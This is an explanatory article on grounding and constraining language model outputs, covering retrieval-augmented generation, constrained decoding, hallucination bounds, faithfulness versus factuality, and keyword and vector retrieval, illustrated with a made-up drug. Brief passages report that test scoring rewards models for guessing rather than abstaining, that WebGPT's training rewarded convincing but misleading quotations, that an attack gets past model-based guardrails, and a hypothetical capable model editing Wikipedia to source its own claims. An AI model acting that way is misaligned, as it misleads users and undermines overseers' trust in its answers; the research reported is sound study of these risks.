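# Grounding and constraining language model outputs with external content

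## What grounding and constraining mean

Grounding and constraining are two ways to control the output of a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Grounding ties the content of an answer to documents or data from outside the model, such as a product manual or a body of case law. Constraining uses other software to enforce rules on the answer, such as requiring it to be valid computer code or to name an item from a fixed list. Developers use both because a model on its own relies on what it learned in training, and readers can't tell from the fluency of an answer whether it is right.

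*Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company whose chatbot should answer only from articles the company considers authoritative. Similarly, a hospital might want its assistant to answer questions from doctors and nurses using only the hospital's own drug handbook. Suppose the handbook has an entry for a made-up drug, fictamol, with a maximum dose of 40 mg a day, or 20 mg a day for patients with kidney disease.

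### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, the probability of a token $w$ with logit $u(w)$ is

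$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{u(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{u(w')/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Software called the decoder then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, builds its account of text generation on the idea that anything that can predict the next word can also generate text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions.

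The output depends a good deal on how the decoder picks each token. The Washington slides use the opening "The city of Paris is". A decoder that always takes the most probable token continues with "the capital of France", while one that samples from the full distribution may produce "accordion Tuesday gravel".

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained generation, writes this as

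$$P(s_0,\ldots,s_n)=\prod_{i=0}^{n}P(s_i\mid s_{<i})$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. One consequence is that early mistakes persist. If the decoder picks "60" after "The maximum dose of fictamol is", the rest of the reply continues from 60, quite possibly with a fluent explanation of why 60 is right. Not every model writes strictly from left to right. Diffusion language models refine many positions over a series of steps, and *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) adapts some kinds of constraint to them.

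### Why stored knowledge fails

No step in this loop retrieves text from a source. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The facts encoded in the weights make up the model's parametric knowledge. Some of these facts are wrong because the training text was wrong, and others are out of date because the weights don't change after training. Adding search results to the prompt can help. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, reports that this raised the accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, by 47 percentage points on FreshQA, a test that includes questions whose answers change over time.

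Invented facts need more explaining, because they appear even when the training text is free of errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare producing valid statements with the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this sorting too: count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. A model that sorts badly must therefore also produce errors, and the paper proves that

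$$g \geq 2m - \frac{v}{f} - \delta$$

Here $g$ is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $m$ is its error rate at sorting an even mix of valid and false statements. The fraction $v/f$ is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only sort right dates from wrong ones at chance, with an error rate near one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the fraction is tiny and the bound is close to one. A related result covers facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Dose limits in one hospital's handbook are much like birthdays because they are arbitrary to a model,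 and the public text it learned from seldom or never repeats them.

The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large body of text. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", which is called abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because of the way models are usually tested. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average. Abstaining scores zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher average score.

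Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test of factual recall from an independent testing firm, penalizes wrong answers instead. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. The questions are hard, so everyday use would probably produce fewer errors. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained from or answered in part. A small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 8%, so a low rate evidently reflects readiness to abstain more than breadth of knowledge.

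*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of such errors on all inputs. The proof does not establish how often they occur on any particular kind of question, which is what matters to a hospital.

### Grounded, true, or only one of the two

With the handbook supplied, a reply can be judged by two standards, groundedness and factuality. Kenthapadi and colleagues call a response grounded when every claim in it traces back to a document in a collection that the user has specified. A claim is a single statement that a reader could check by itself. Factuality is agreement with the world. Many papers call groundedness "faithfulness". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *RT4CHART*, a method for finding ungrounded claims that judges faithfulness strictly against the text the system retrieved for the question. It labels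 each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless, where baseless means that the text neither supports nor contradicts the claim. One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to fail the whole answer.

Suppose the hospital's assistant mistakenly searches last year's handbook, which wrongly gave the maximum as 60 mg. The reply "60 mg a day" is then grounded but false. Now suppose the assistant has the right edition, but the entry omits the fact that fictamol causes drowsiness. The reply "40 mg a day, and it may cause drowsiness" is then true but ungrounded.

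Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the two standards formally. Their definitions amount to a comparison of sets. Let $K$ be the claims in an answer, $S$ the claims that the reference text supports, $C$ the claims that it contradicts, and $F$ the specific claims that are untrue:

$$\text{unfaithful} \iff K \not\subseteq S$$

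$$\text{factually incorrect} \iff K \cap (C \cup F) \neq \varnothing$$

In words, an answer is unfaithful if it makes at least one claim that the reference doesn't support. It is factually incorrect if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim such as a date or a dose is untrue. The drowsiness reply is unfaithful but not factually incorrect. The 60 mg reply is faithful to the old handbook but factually incorrect, because the dose is wrong. When the old handbook is the reference, the second formula also counts the correct answer of 40 mg as a factual error, because it contradicts the handbook. This is harmless in a quiz with carefully checked answers, but it can do harm in a hospital with an outdated handbook.

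Mixing up the two standards distorts published measurements. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 model answers for factual correctness and compared the labels with those of automatic graders. Graders that checked for support in the reference tended to mark correct answers as hallucinations when the answers included true information missing from the reference. Rewording the graders' instructions to ask about factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels in most cases. The word "hallucination" makes the two standards easy to confuse. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that the term once referred to output without support in the input and has since widened to cover anything factually wrong.

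Yu and colleagues argue that a reader can verify a grounded answer using only the retrieved documents, which makes audits possible. Their example is a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so the company's own documents are a better authority than anything a model learned in training. But a grounded answer can still be false if the documents contain errors. Huang points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, a method that makes the model rely more on the passage can make the answer more faithful to it but less accurate.

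A grounded answer can also fail to address the question. Suppose a nurse asks about a patient with kidney disease, and the assistant replies that the maximum dose of fictamol is 40 mg a day. The reply repeats the handbook almost word for word, but it would allow twice the safe dose for that patient. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, guards against a milder version of this problem. In its grounding test, a reply that the document fully supports still fails if it is too vague to answer the request.

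### Where external content can act

A system can add external content before the model writes, while it writes, or afterwards. The most common way to add it beforehand is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), whose first systems date from 2020. A component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, the corpus, and ranks its passages by relevance to the question. Software then places the highest-ranked passages in the model's context, all the text the model receives before it writes.

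| Stage | Method | In the hospital assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Retrieval | A search finds the fictamol entry and software adds it to the prompt | The search returns an old edition, or the model disregards the entry |
| During generation | Constrained decoding | The decoder allows only "20" or "40" where the dose belongs | The decoder picks 40 for a patient with kidney disease |
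| After generation | Citations | Each statement carries a pointer to a handbook page | The page does not support the statement |
| After generation | Checker | A second program or model compares each claim with the entry | The checker passes an unsupported claim |
| After generation | Filter | A fixed rule holds back any reply with a dose above 40 mg | The reply spells out "sixty" and the rule looks only for digits |

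Designers can combine these methods, but most of them do not prevent the others from failing. A wrong answer can have several causes, and Huang describes how to tell them apart. If the assistant wrongly replies "60 mg", an engineer can paste the correct entry into the prompt by hand. If the reply becomes correct, the search was at fault, and if it stays wrong, the model had the evidence and did not use it. The engineer can then move the entry elsewhere in the prompt to test whether its position was the problem.

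Huang identifies five points of intervention: the input evidence, the token scores, the model's internal states, the claims in a finished draft, and the decision whether to answer. Internal states account for 48 of the 116 works, a share Huang attributes to the review's emphasis. Changing internal states can alter how a model uses a document, but it adds no new text to the system.

The meaning of "constrained decoding" also varies. Kenthapadi and colleagues use it for methods that only favour grounded answers, such as generating several replies and keeping the one that scores best for grounding. More recent papers mostly use it for methods that block, at each step, every token that would break a formal rule.

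### Requests and rules

The simplest way to ground a model is to give it an instruction in the prompt. For example, a developer can tell an assistant to answer only from a handbook and to admit when the handbook has no answer. The model conditions each next token on the prompt, so the instruction changes the probabilities of different outputs, often by a lot, but doesn't make any output impossible.

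Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, the model answered "2" or "3", although the prompt contained the word and the correct answer is one.

Prompts in the FACTS grounding test also tell the model to use only the supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues list, passed 74.2% of the time. Some of the failures were replies that didn't address the request, rather than replies that broke the instruction to use only the document.

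A rule in code works differently. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a constrained decoder sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, these tokens end up with a probability of exactly zero, and the remaining ones share the whole. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$P'(w)=\frac{P(w)}{\sum_{w'\in A}P(w')}$$

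Suppose the model is about to write the dose of fictamol and gives "40" a probability of 0.50, "60" 0.30, "20" 0.15 and all other tokens 0.05 together. The decoder allows only "20" and "40". Their probabilities sum to 0.65, so "40" rises to 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77, and "20" to about 0.23. The decoder cannot output "60" in that position, however the question is worded and whatever probability the model gives it.

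However, the rule guarantees only that the output takes a permitted form. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits its guarantee to what the decoder can emit, excluding the probabilities the model assigns and the correctness of the meaning. For the patient with kidney disease, the decoder in the example still picks the wrong dose about three times in four. The hospital could tighten the rule with a program that looks up the patient's kidney function in the medical record and allows only "20" if there is disease. The dose would then depend on the record and the program, either of which may contain a mistake, but no longer on the model's output probabilities.

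Code can also enforce a step without making its outcome reliable. The hospital can require every reply to pass a checker before a nurse sees it, and if the software has no path around the checker, no prompt to the assistant can skip it. But when the checker is itself a language model, its verdict is also a prediction. Kenthapadi and colleagues cite an attack that gets past model-based guardrails, which are components outside a model that inspect or alter its inputs, outputs or actions. Requests are still useful because nobody knows how to write a formal rule for "explain this gently to a worried patient".

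### Open-source code and open-weight models

Which of these methods a hospital can use depends partly on which software and models it can obtain. Open-source code has a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses two open-source libraries for constrained decoding, Outlines and XGrammar. Cheng and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose weights are public and which people can run on their own machines. People can't learn the training data or the training code from the weights alone, and the licence may restrict how they use the weights. Even researchers use these terms loosely. Kalai and colleagues, for example, call DeepSeek-V3 "open-source", though "open-weight" would be safer.

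Open-source code can work with a closed model, and an open-weight model can be part of a proprietary product. Huang's comparison of methods by the access they need shows when it matters whether a model's weights are open. Retrieval and the revision of finished drafts require only an interface that accepts and returns text, so a hospital that rents a closed model can do both with open-source tools. Methods that alter token scores need access to those scores, called logits. The hospital can block "60" itself if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but with a rented model it can do so only if the provider offers a way.

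## Origins in question answering and content control

The software that a hospital can download today to ground and constrain model outputs comes from two lines of research. Some researchers wanted programs that could answer questions from a large collection of documents, and they mostly measured how many answers were right. Others wanted to control the topic, tone or wording of generated text, and they measured how often the text had the desired property and how well it read. Researchers in both lines became concerned with safety only gradually, as the choice of what to measure in their tests shows.

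### Answers from documents

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) presented DrQA, a system that answered factual questions from about five million Wikipedia articles. Earlier systems such as IBM's DeepQA combined many sources and relied on the same fact appearing in several of them. With Wikipedia alone, the answer might appear only once, so DrQA had to be precise.

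DrQA's retriever compared the words and word pairs in a question with those in each Wikipedia article and returned five articles. A neural network called the reader then scored the positions in those articles as possible starts and ends of the answer, and the system output the best-scoring stretch of text. Since DrQA copied every answer from these articles, even its wrong answers were text from Wikipedia.

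Chen and colleagues scored their system by exact match, the share of questions where the output is identical to a reference answer. On SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about particular Wikipedia paragraphs, the reader scored 69.5% when given the right paragraph. A streamlined version scored 49.4% with the right article and 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. The retriever found a page containing the answer for 77.8% of the questions, so failed searches explain only part of the drop. Many errors came from sentences that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Some questions were ambiguous without the paragraph their writer had seen.

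DrQA's retriever used a fixed formula, so it couldn't learn from the reader's mistakes. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained the retriever and the reader together in *REALM*. They gave the system sentences with missing words and raised the score of any passage that helped it predict them. They wanted to move facts out of the model's weights and into a collection that people could inspect. REALM reached 40.4% exact match on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. T5, a model about 30 times larger that answered from its weights alone, reached 34.5%.

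### The 2020 RAG formula

REALM still copied its answers from passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a similar retriever to BART, a model that writes its own text, and called the method RAG. Their corpus was 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. For a question $x$, the retriever selects the $k$ best passages, and the probability of an answer $y$ is

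$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability the retriever assigns to passage $z$, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that the model generates $y$ given $x$ and $z$.

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of fictamol, and the retriever gives 0.7 to the current handbook entry and 0.3 to last year's, which wrongly says 60 mg. After reading the current entry, the model writes "40" with probability 0.9 and "60" with probability 0.02. After reading the old one, it writes "40" with probability 0.1 and "60" with probability 0.8. Then

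$$p(40)=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$$

$$p(60)=0.7\times0.02+0.3\times0.8\approx0.25$$

The system answers "40". If the retriever had weighted the old entry 0.7 and the other 0.3, the system would have answered "60", which would have scored 0.57 against 0.34 for "40", even though the model would have read both entries just as well.

Guu and colleagues derived how training changes the retriever in a model of this kind. Each training step moves the relevance score of a passage in proportion to

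$$r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the answer in the training data. If that answer is "40", $r$ is about +0.25 for the current entry and −0.25 for the old one, so the retriever learns to prefer the current one. If the training data wrongly gives "60", the values are about −0.64 and +0.64, and the retriever learns to prefer the outdated entry. It learns which passages lead to the expected answer, whether or not they are true.

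Lewis and colleagues also built a variant, RAG-Token, that computes the sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. This helped with writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts, but RAG-Token can also combine facts that don't belong together. Suppose one passage contains "40 daily", another contains "60 weekly", and the two have equal weight. At each word, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the word in the passage it is using and 0.1 to the alternative. Summing over whole answers gives "40 daily" a probability of 0.41 and "60 daily", which neither passage supports, a probability of 0.09. Summing at each word gives both answers a probability of 0.25.

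RAG reached 44.5% exact match on Natural Questions. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, it still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, while a system that can only copy answers from the passages would get none. Some of those answers may have drawn on hints in the passages, and others may have come from parametric knowledge. Exact match counts both as correct, so it does not measure groundedness. Lewis and colleagues also had people compare clues written by RAG and by BART alone, and the judges found RAG more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and BART in 7.1%.

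In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues asked about 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, RAG named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 ones. When the copy and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. A developer can therefore update the system by replacing its documents, without retraining it. This also implies that anyone else who can edit the documents can change the system's answers.

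Later systems kept the name RAG but changed the mechanism. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes how RETRO used a very large collection of text to match bigger models that had no such collection, and how Atlas let developers update the collection separately from the generator. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, still give the 2020 formula, but the standard procedure they describe puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt. The passages no longer have explicit weights, and the model has to resolve any conflict between them, such as when two editions of a handbook disagree.

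### Answers with quoted evidence

These systems gave short answers, which a program could compare with a reference. Paragraph-length answers need human judges, who can't research every statement from scratch. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model collect quotations while it browsed the web, so that judges could check the answer against them.

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that used text commands to search the web, follow links, scroll and quote. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, judges preferred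 its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with WebGPT's citations removed to make the comparison fair.

Nakano and colleagues warned that this training rewards quotations that judges find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources, and one answer included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

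*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that gave an answer followed by a quotation from a web page. During the quotation, the decoder allowed only text that appeared in the page. Without this constraint, the trained model copied the text exactly about 75% of the time.

An exact quotation can still fail to support the answer. Menick and colleagues tried the same constraint on a model that had only a few examples in its prompt and no special training. On questions from the Reddit forum, raters accepted just 20.7% of its answers as both plausible and supported by the quotation. With training and a choice among 16 candidate answers, the figure rose to 67%. The best version reached 80% on Natural Questions. When the system declined the 30% of questions on which it scored worst, the figures rose to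 about 80% on the Reddit questions and 90% on Natural Questions. The samples were small, with 121 Reddit questions and 115 from Natural Questions.

GopherCite wrote its answer first and then chose a quotation based on that answer. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected the reason for the answer. A reader could use the quotation to check the claim, but not to learn how the model arrived at it.

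GopherCite also showed that an answer can be supported by a source without being true. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an article about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer would have been hard to support, because a search is unlikely to find a page that denies the slogan.

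### Control of generated text

The simplest way to control generated text is a blocklist, a list of words that the decoder may not output. Researchers in machine translation instead wanted certain words to appear, such as a client's preferred term for a product.

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, changed beam search so that translations include required words. Beam search keeps several partial translations and extends the most promising ones. Their version keeps a separate group of partial translations for each number of required words already placed. If the only required word is "fictamol", one group contains translations without it and another contains translations with it, and the decoder returns the best finished translation from the second group. Hokamp and Liu measured translation quality with a human in the loop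 and when adapting a system to a specialist field.

The number of groups grows with the number of required words, which slows the search. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) avoids this by dividing a single group of fixed size among the requirements. Forcing a word into a sentence can also make it ungrammatical. According to *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021), this problem is worst in languages with many word endings, because the required form may not agree with the words around it. The search also guarantees only that the required word appears, so "give fictamol" and "never give fictamol" both satisfy a requirement to include "fictamol".

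Other researchers wanted to control style or topic, which no list of words fully captures. *CTRL* (2019) describes a model whose training texts each began with a label, called a control code. The model learned the probability of a text given its code, so a user could choose the kind of text by choosing a code. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, explains that one code marked text from English Wikipedia and others marked posts from particular Reddit forums. The Wikipedia code made the output resemble an encyclopedia article but didn't retrieve one.

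Developers had to choose the codes before training a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, avoided retraining with a method called PPLM. It combines an existing model's probability for a text $x$ with a small classifier's estimate that the text has an attribute $a$, such as being about science:

$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$$

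Suppose the model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being about science. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling, the second continuation rises from 40% to about 86%. PPLM can't calculate this for every possible text, so it approximates the result. Before each token, it computes how to change the model's internal activations to raise the classifier's score, adjusts them slightly, and recomputes the token probabilities. A penalty keeps these probabilities close to the original model's, because otherwise the text soon becomes unnatural.

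Human raters judged 11.1% of GPT-2's texts to be on topic. With PPLM, which also picked the best of several samples, the share rose to 51.7%. Fluency fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.52 on a five-point scale. In direct comparisons, PPLM did better than CTRL on topic (56.0% to 50.0%) but worse on positive or negative tone (70.0% to 76.7%). *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes a successor, GeDi, which replaced PPLM's classifier with small language models trained on text with a given attribute.

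### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared several of these methods on the same task in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had models continue them, and scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial classifier of rude or disrespectful comments. Their main measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

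| Method applied to GPT-2 | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Control token for non-toxic text | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word blocklist | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Raising the scores of non-toxic words | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM (10 continuations per opening) | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The blocklist made little difference, so most of the toxicity that the classifier detected did not depend on the listed words. PPLM has the lowest figures, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per opening, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one. With 25 continuations, PPLM's 0.17 would have been between 0.17 and 0.37, so it may not have beaten further training.

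Perspective API also makes mistakes that affect every row. Classifiers of this kind tend to overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities, such as "I'm a gay man", and in African American English. The researchers agreed with the classifier 80% of the time in a sample of 100 GPT-2 texts.

### What the scores left out

Measures like exact match and rater approval are averages that count a wrong film title the same as a wrong dose. Small samples also can't rule out rare errors. Even if all 115 of GopherCite's answers on Natural Questions had passed, a true failure rate of 2.6% would still have been plausible. RealToxicityPrompts came closer to measuring rare failures because it looked for the worst of many attempts. Its figure of 0.23 for further training implies that at least one continuation in 100 was toxic on average. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a later Google model,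 considers even that rate very problematic for applications.

These tests mostly did not include hostile users. Gehman and colleagues used openings that people had written for other purposes. Dathathri and colleagues did test PPLM on strings designed to make plain GPT-2 produce racist text, and the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. But a determined attacker would search for strings that work against PPLM. Among ordinary openings, toxicity fell for those that mentioned Asians or Jews but rose from 8% to 10% for those that mentioned Black people.

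The question-answering systems generally trusted their sources. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that Wikipedia would probably never be entirely factual, but their experiment with old and new copies tested outdated documents, not malicious ones. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. Menick and colleagues argued that a list of approved sites would not be a complete solution because good sources also contain errors and no list would cover every question. By 2026, misleading documents had become a separate research topic, and Sunil and colleagues include them in one of the four themes of their survey.

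None of these tests covered everyday use, where documents change and people come to rely on the answers. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than they deserved, but they did not measure whether users trusted it too much. They also considered that a more capable model with access to the live web might, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own claim. They judged this risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links, but argued that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training.

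## Finding the right passages

A drug handbook may run to thousands of pages, but a RAG system gives the model only a few short extracts from it. If the relevant extract isn't among them, the model has to answer without it. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them, as Sunil and colleagues describe.

### Splitting the documents

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) describes a retriever called DPR that searches Wikipedia split into 21 million blocks of 100 words, each preceded by its article's title. In early trials, fixed-length blocks worked better than natural paragraphs.

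Their software removed tables and lists before splitting the text into passages. A drug handbook may well list its doses in tables, so the same step could delete the doses a nurse needs. Software that keeps tables can still cut one in half, leaving "20 mg" in one passage and the heading "kidney disease" in another.

Ordinary text has the same problem. Suppose the fictamol entry is split between two passages. The first ends "Fictamol: the maximum dose is 40 mg a day". The second begins "In kidney disease, the maximum dose is 20 mg a day" and never names the drug. To address this, the AI company Anthropic tested adding some context to each passage before indexing it. With vector search, described below, this reduced by 35% the rate at which relevant passages were missing from the top 20 results.

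### Scoring by keywords

BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, adds up a score for each word $t$ of the question $q$ that appears in a passage $d$. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, give a common version:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The logarithm measures how rare the word is, where $N$ is the number of passages and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The fraction rises with $f_t$, the number of times the word appears in this passage, but never reaches one, so repeating a word can add only a limited amount to the passage's score. The length of the passage is $|d|$ and the average length is $L$. The constant $b$ controls how much the formula penalizes long passages, and $k_1$ controls how quickly the benefit of repetition levels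 off.

Suppose the handbook has 10,000 passages. "Fictamol" appears in 4 of them, "kidney" in 300 and "dose" in 4,000, which gives these words rarity weights of 7.7, 3.5 and 0.9. If $k_1$ is 0.9, the value Karpukhin and colleagues used, a word that appears once in a passage of average length adds about 53% of its weight to the passage's score. For the query "fictamol dose kidney", the 40 mg passage scores 4.5 and the kidney passage 2.3. Similar warnings about every other drug also score 2.3, so the kidney passage could be far down the list. If the software repeats the heading "Fictamol" at the start of each passage, the kidney passage scores 6.4 and ranks first.

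The BM25 index lists the passages that contain each word, so the software doesn't have to read the whole handbook for each question. *BM25S* (2024), which describes an open-source implementation, notes that keyword search needs no training and works in many languages. People can also trace which words produced a result. But BM25 doesn't count synonyms as matches. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the relevant passage says "villain".

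### Scoring by vectors

Vector retrieval addresses this by turning text into lists of numbers, called vectors or embeddings. DPR has one neural network, $E_Q$, for questions and another, $E_P$, for passages, and each produces 768 numbers. The score is their dot product:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)$$

To compute the dot product of two vectors, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For example, with only two numbers per vector, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a dot product of zero. DPR stores the passage vectors in FAISS, an open-source library that can search billions of them.

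Training teaches the two networks to give matching texts a high score. For a question $q$ with a relevant passage $p^+$ and irrelevant passages $p^-_1,\ldots,p^-_n$, Karpukhin and colleagues minimize

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The training loss is small when the relevant passage scores well above the others. The choice of irrelevant passages matters a good deal. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on 128 questions at a time and, for each question, used the other questions' passages as irrelevant examples. For each question they also added a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. For a question about the maximum dose of fictamol, this might be a passage about how to store it. From such examples, the networks learn to distinguish a passage that answers the question from one that is only on the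 same topic. With only 1,000 training questions, DPR did better than BM25 on Natural Questions.

### Merging and reranking

Since the two kinds of search make different mistakes, many systems run both and merge the results. Karpukhin and colleagues added the BM25 score to 1.1 times the vector score. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

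| Test | BM25 | DPR | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 71.0 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 85.2 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 71.5 |

Merging results from BM25, a keyword search method, with those from DPR helped on three tests and hurt slightly on two. BM25 beat DPR only on SQuAD, probably in part because the people who wrote its questions reused words from the passages. Keyword search also has an advantage when a nurse types the exact name of a drug.

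Another method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only a passage's position in each list, so the two scores don't need a common scale. Each list adds $1/(60+\text{rank})$ to the passage's score, according to *Result Fusion*, in the documentation for the open-source search library PyTerrier. A passage in third place on both lists gets 2/63, or 0.032. One in first place on one list and twentieth on the other gets 1/61 + 1/80, or 0.029, so the passage that both searches ranked fairly high wins. In *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) found that the method consistently beat the individual systems they combined.

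A slower model, the reranker, can then reorder the best candidates. *RocketQA* (2020) contrasts DPR's design with a cross-encoder, which reads the question and a passage together. This allows a closer comparison, but the software can't compute scores until it has the question. Running a cross-encoder on 21 million passages for every question would be far too slow, so systems use it on a short list. A reranker therefore can't recover a passage that the first search missed. In tests by Anthropic, adding context to passages for both vector and keyword search cut failed retrievals by 49%, and reranking brought the reduction to 67%.

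### Recall at k

The usual measure of a retriever is recall at $k$, the share of the needed passages that appear among the top $k$ results. If $G$ is the set of needed passages and $S_k$ the set of the top $k$,

$$\text{recall at }k=\frac{|S_k\cap G|}{|G|}$$

and researchers average this over many questions. If a nurse needs both the 40 mg passage and the kidney passage, and the top five results include only one of them, recall at 5 is one half. The table above uses a more lenient measure, which counts a question as a success if any passage contains the answer.

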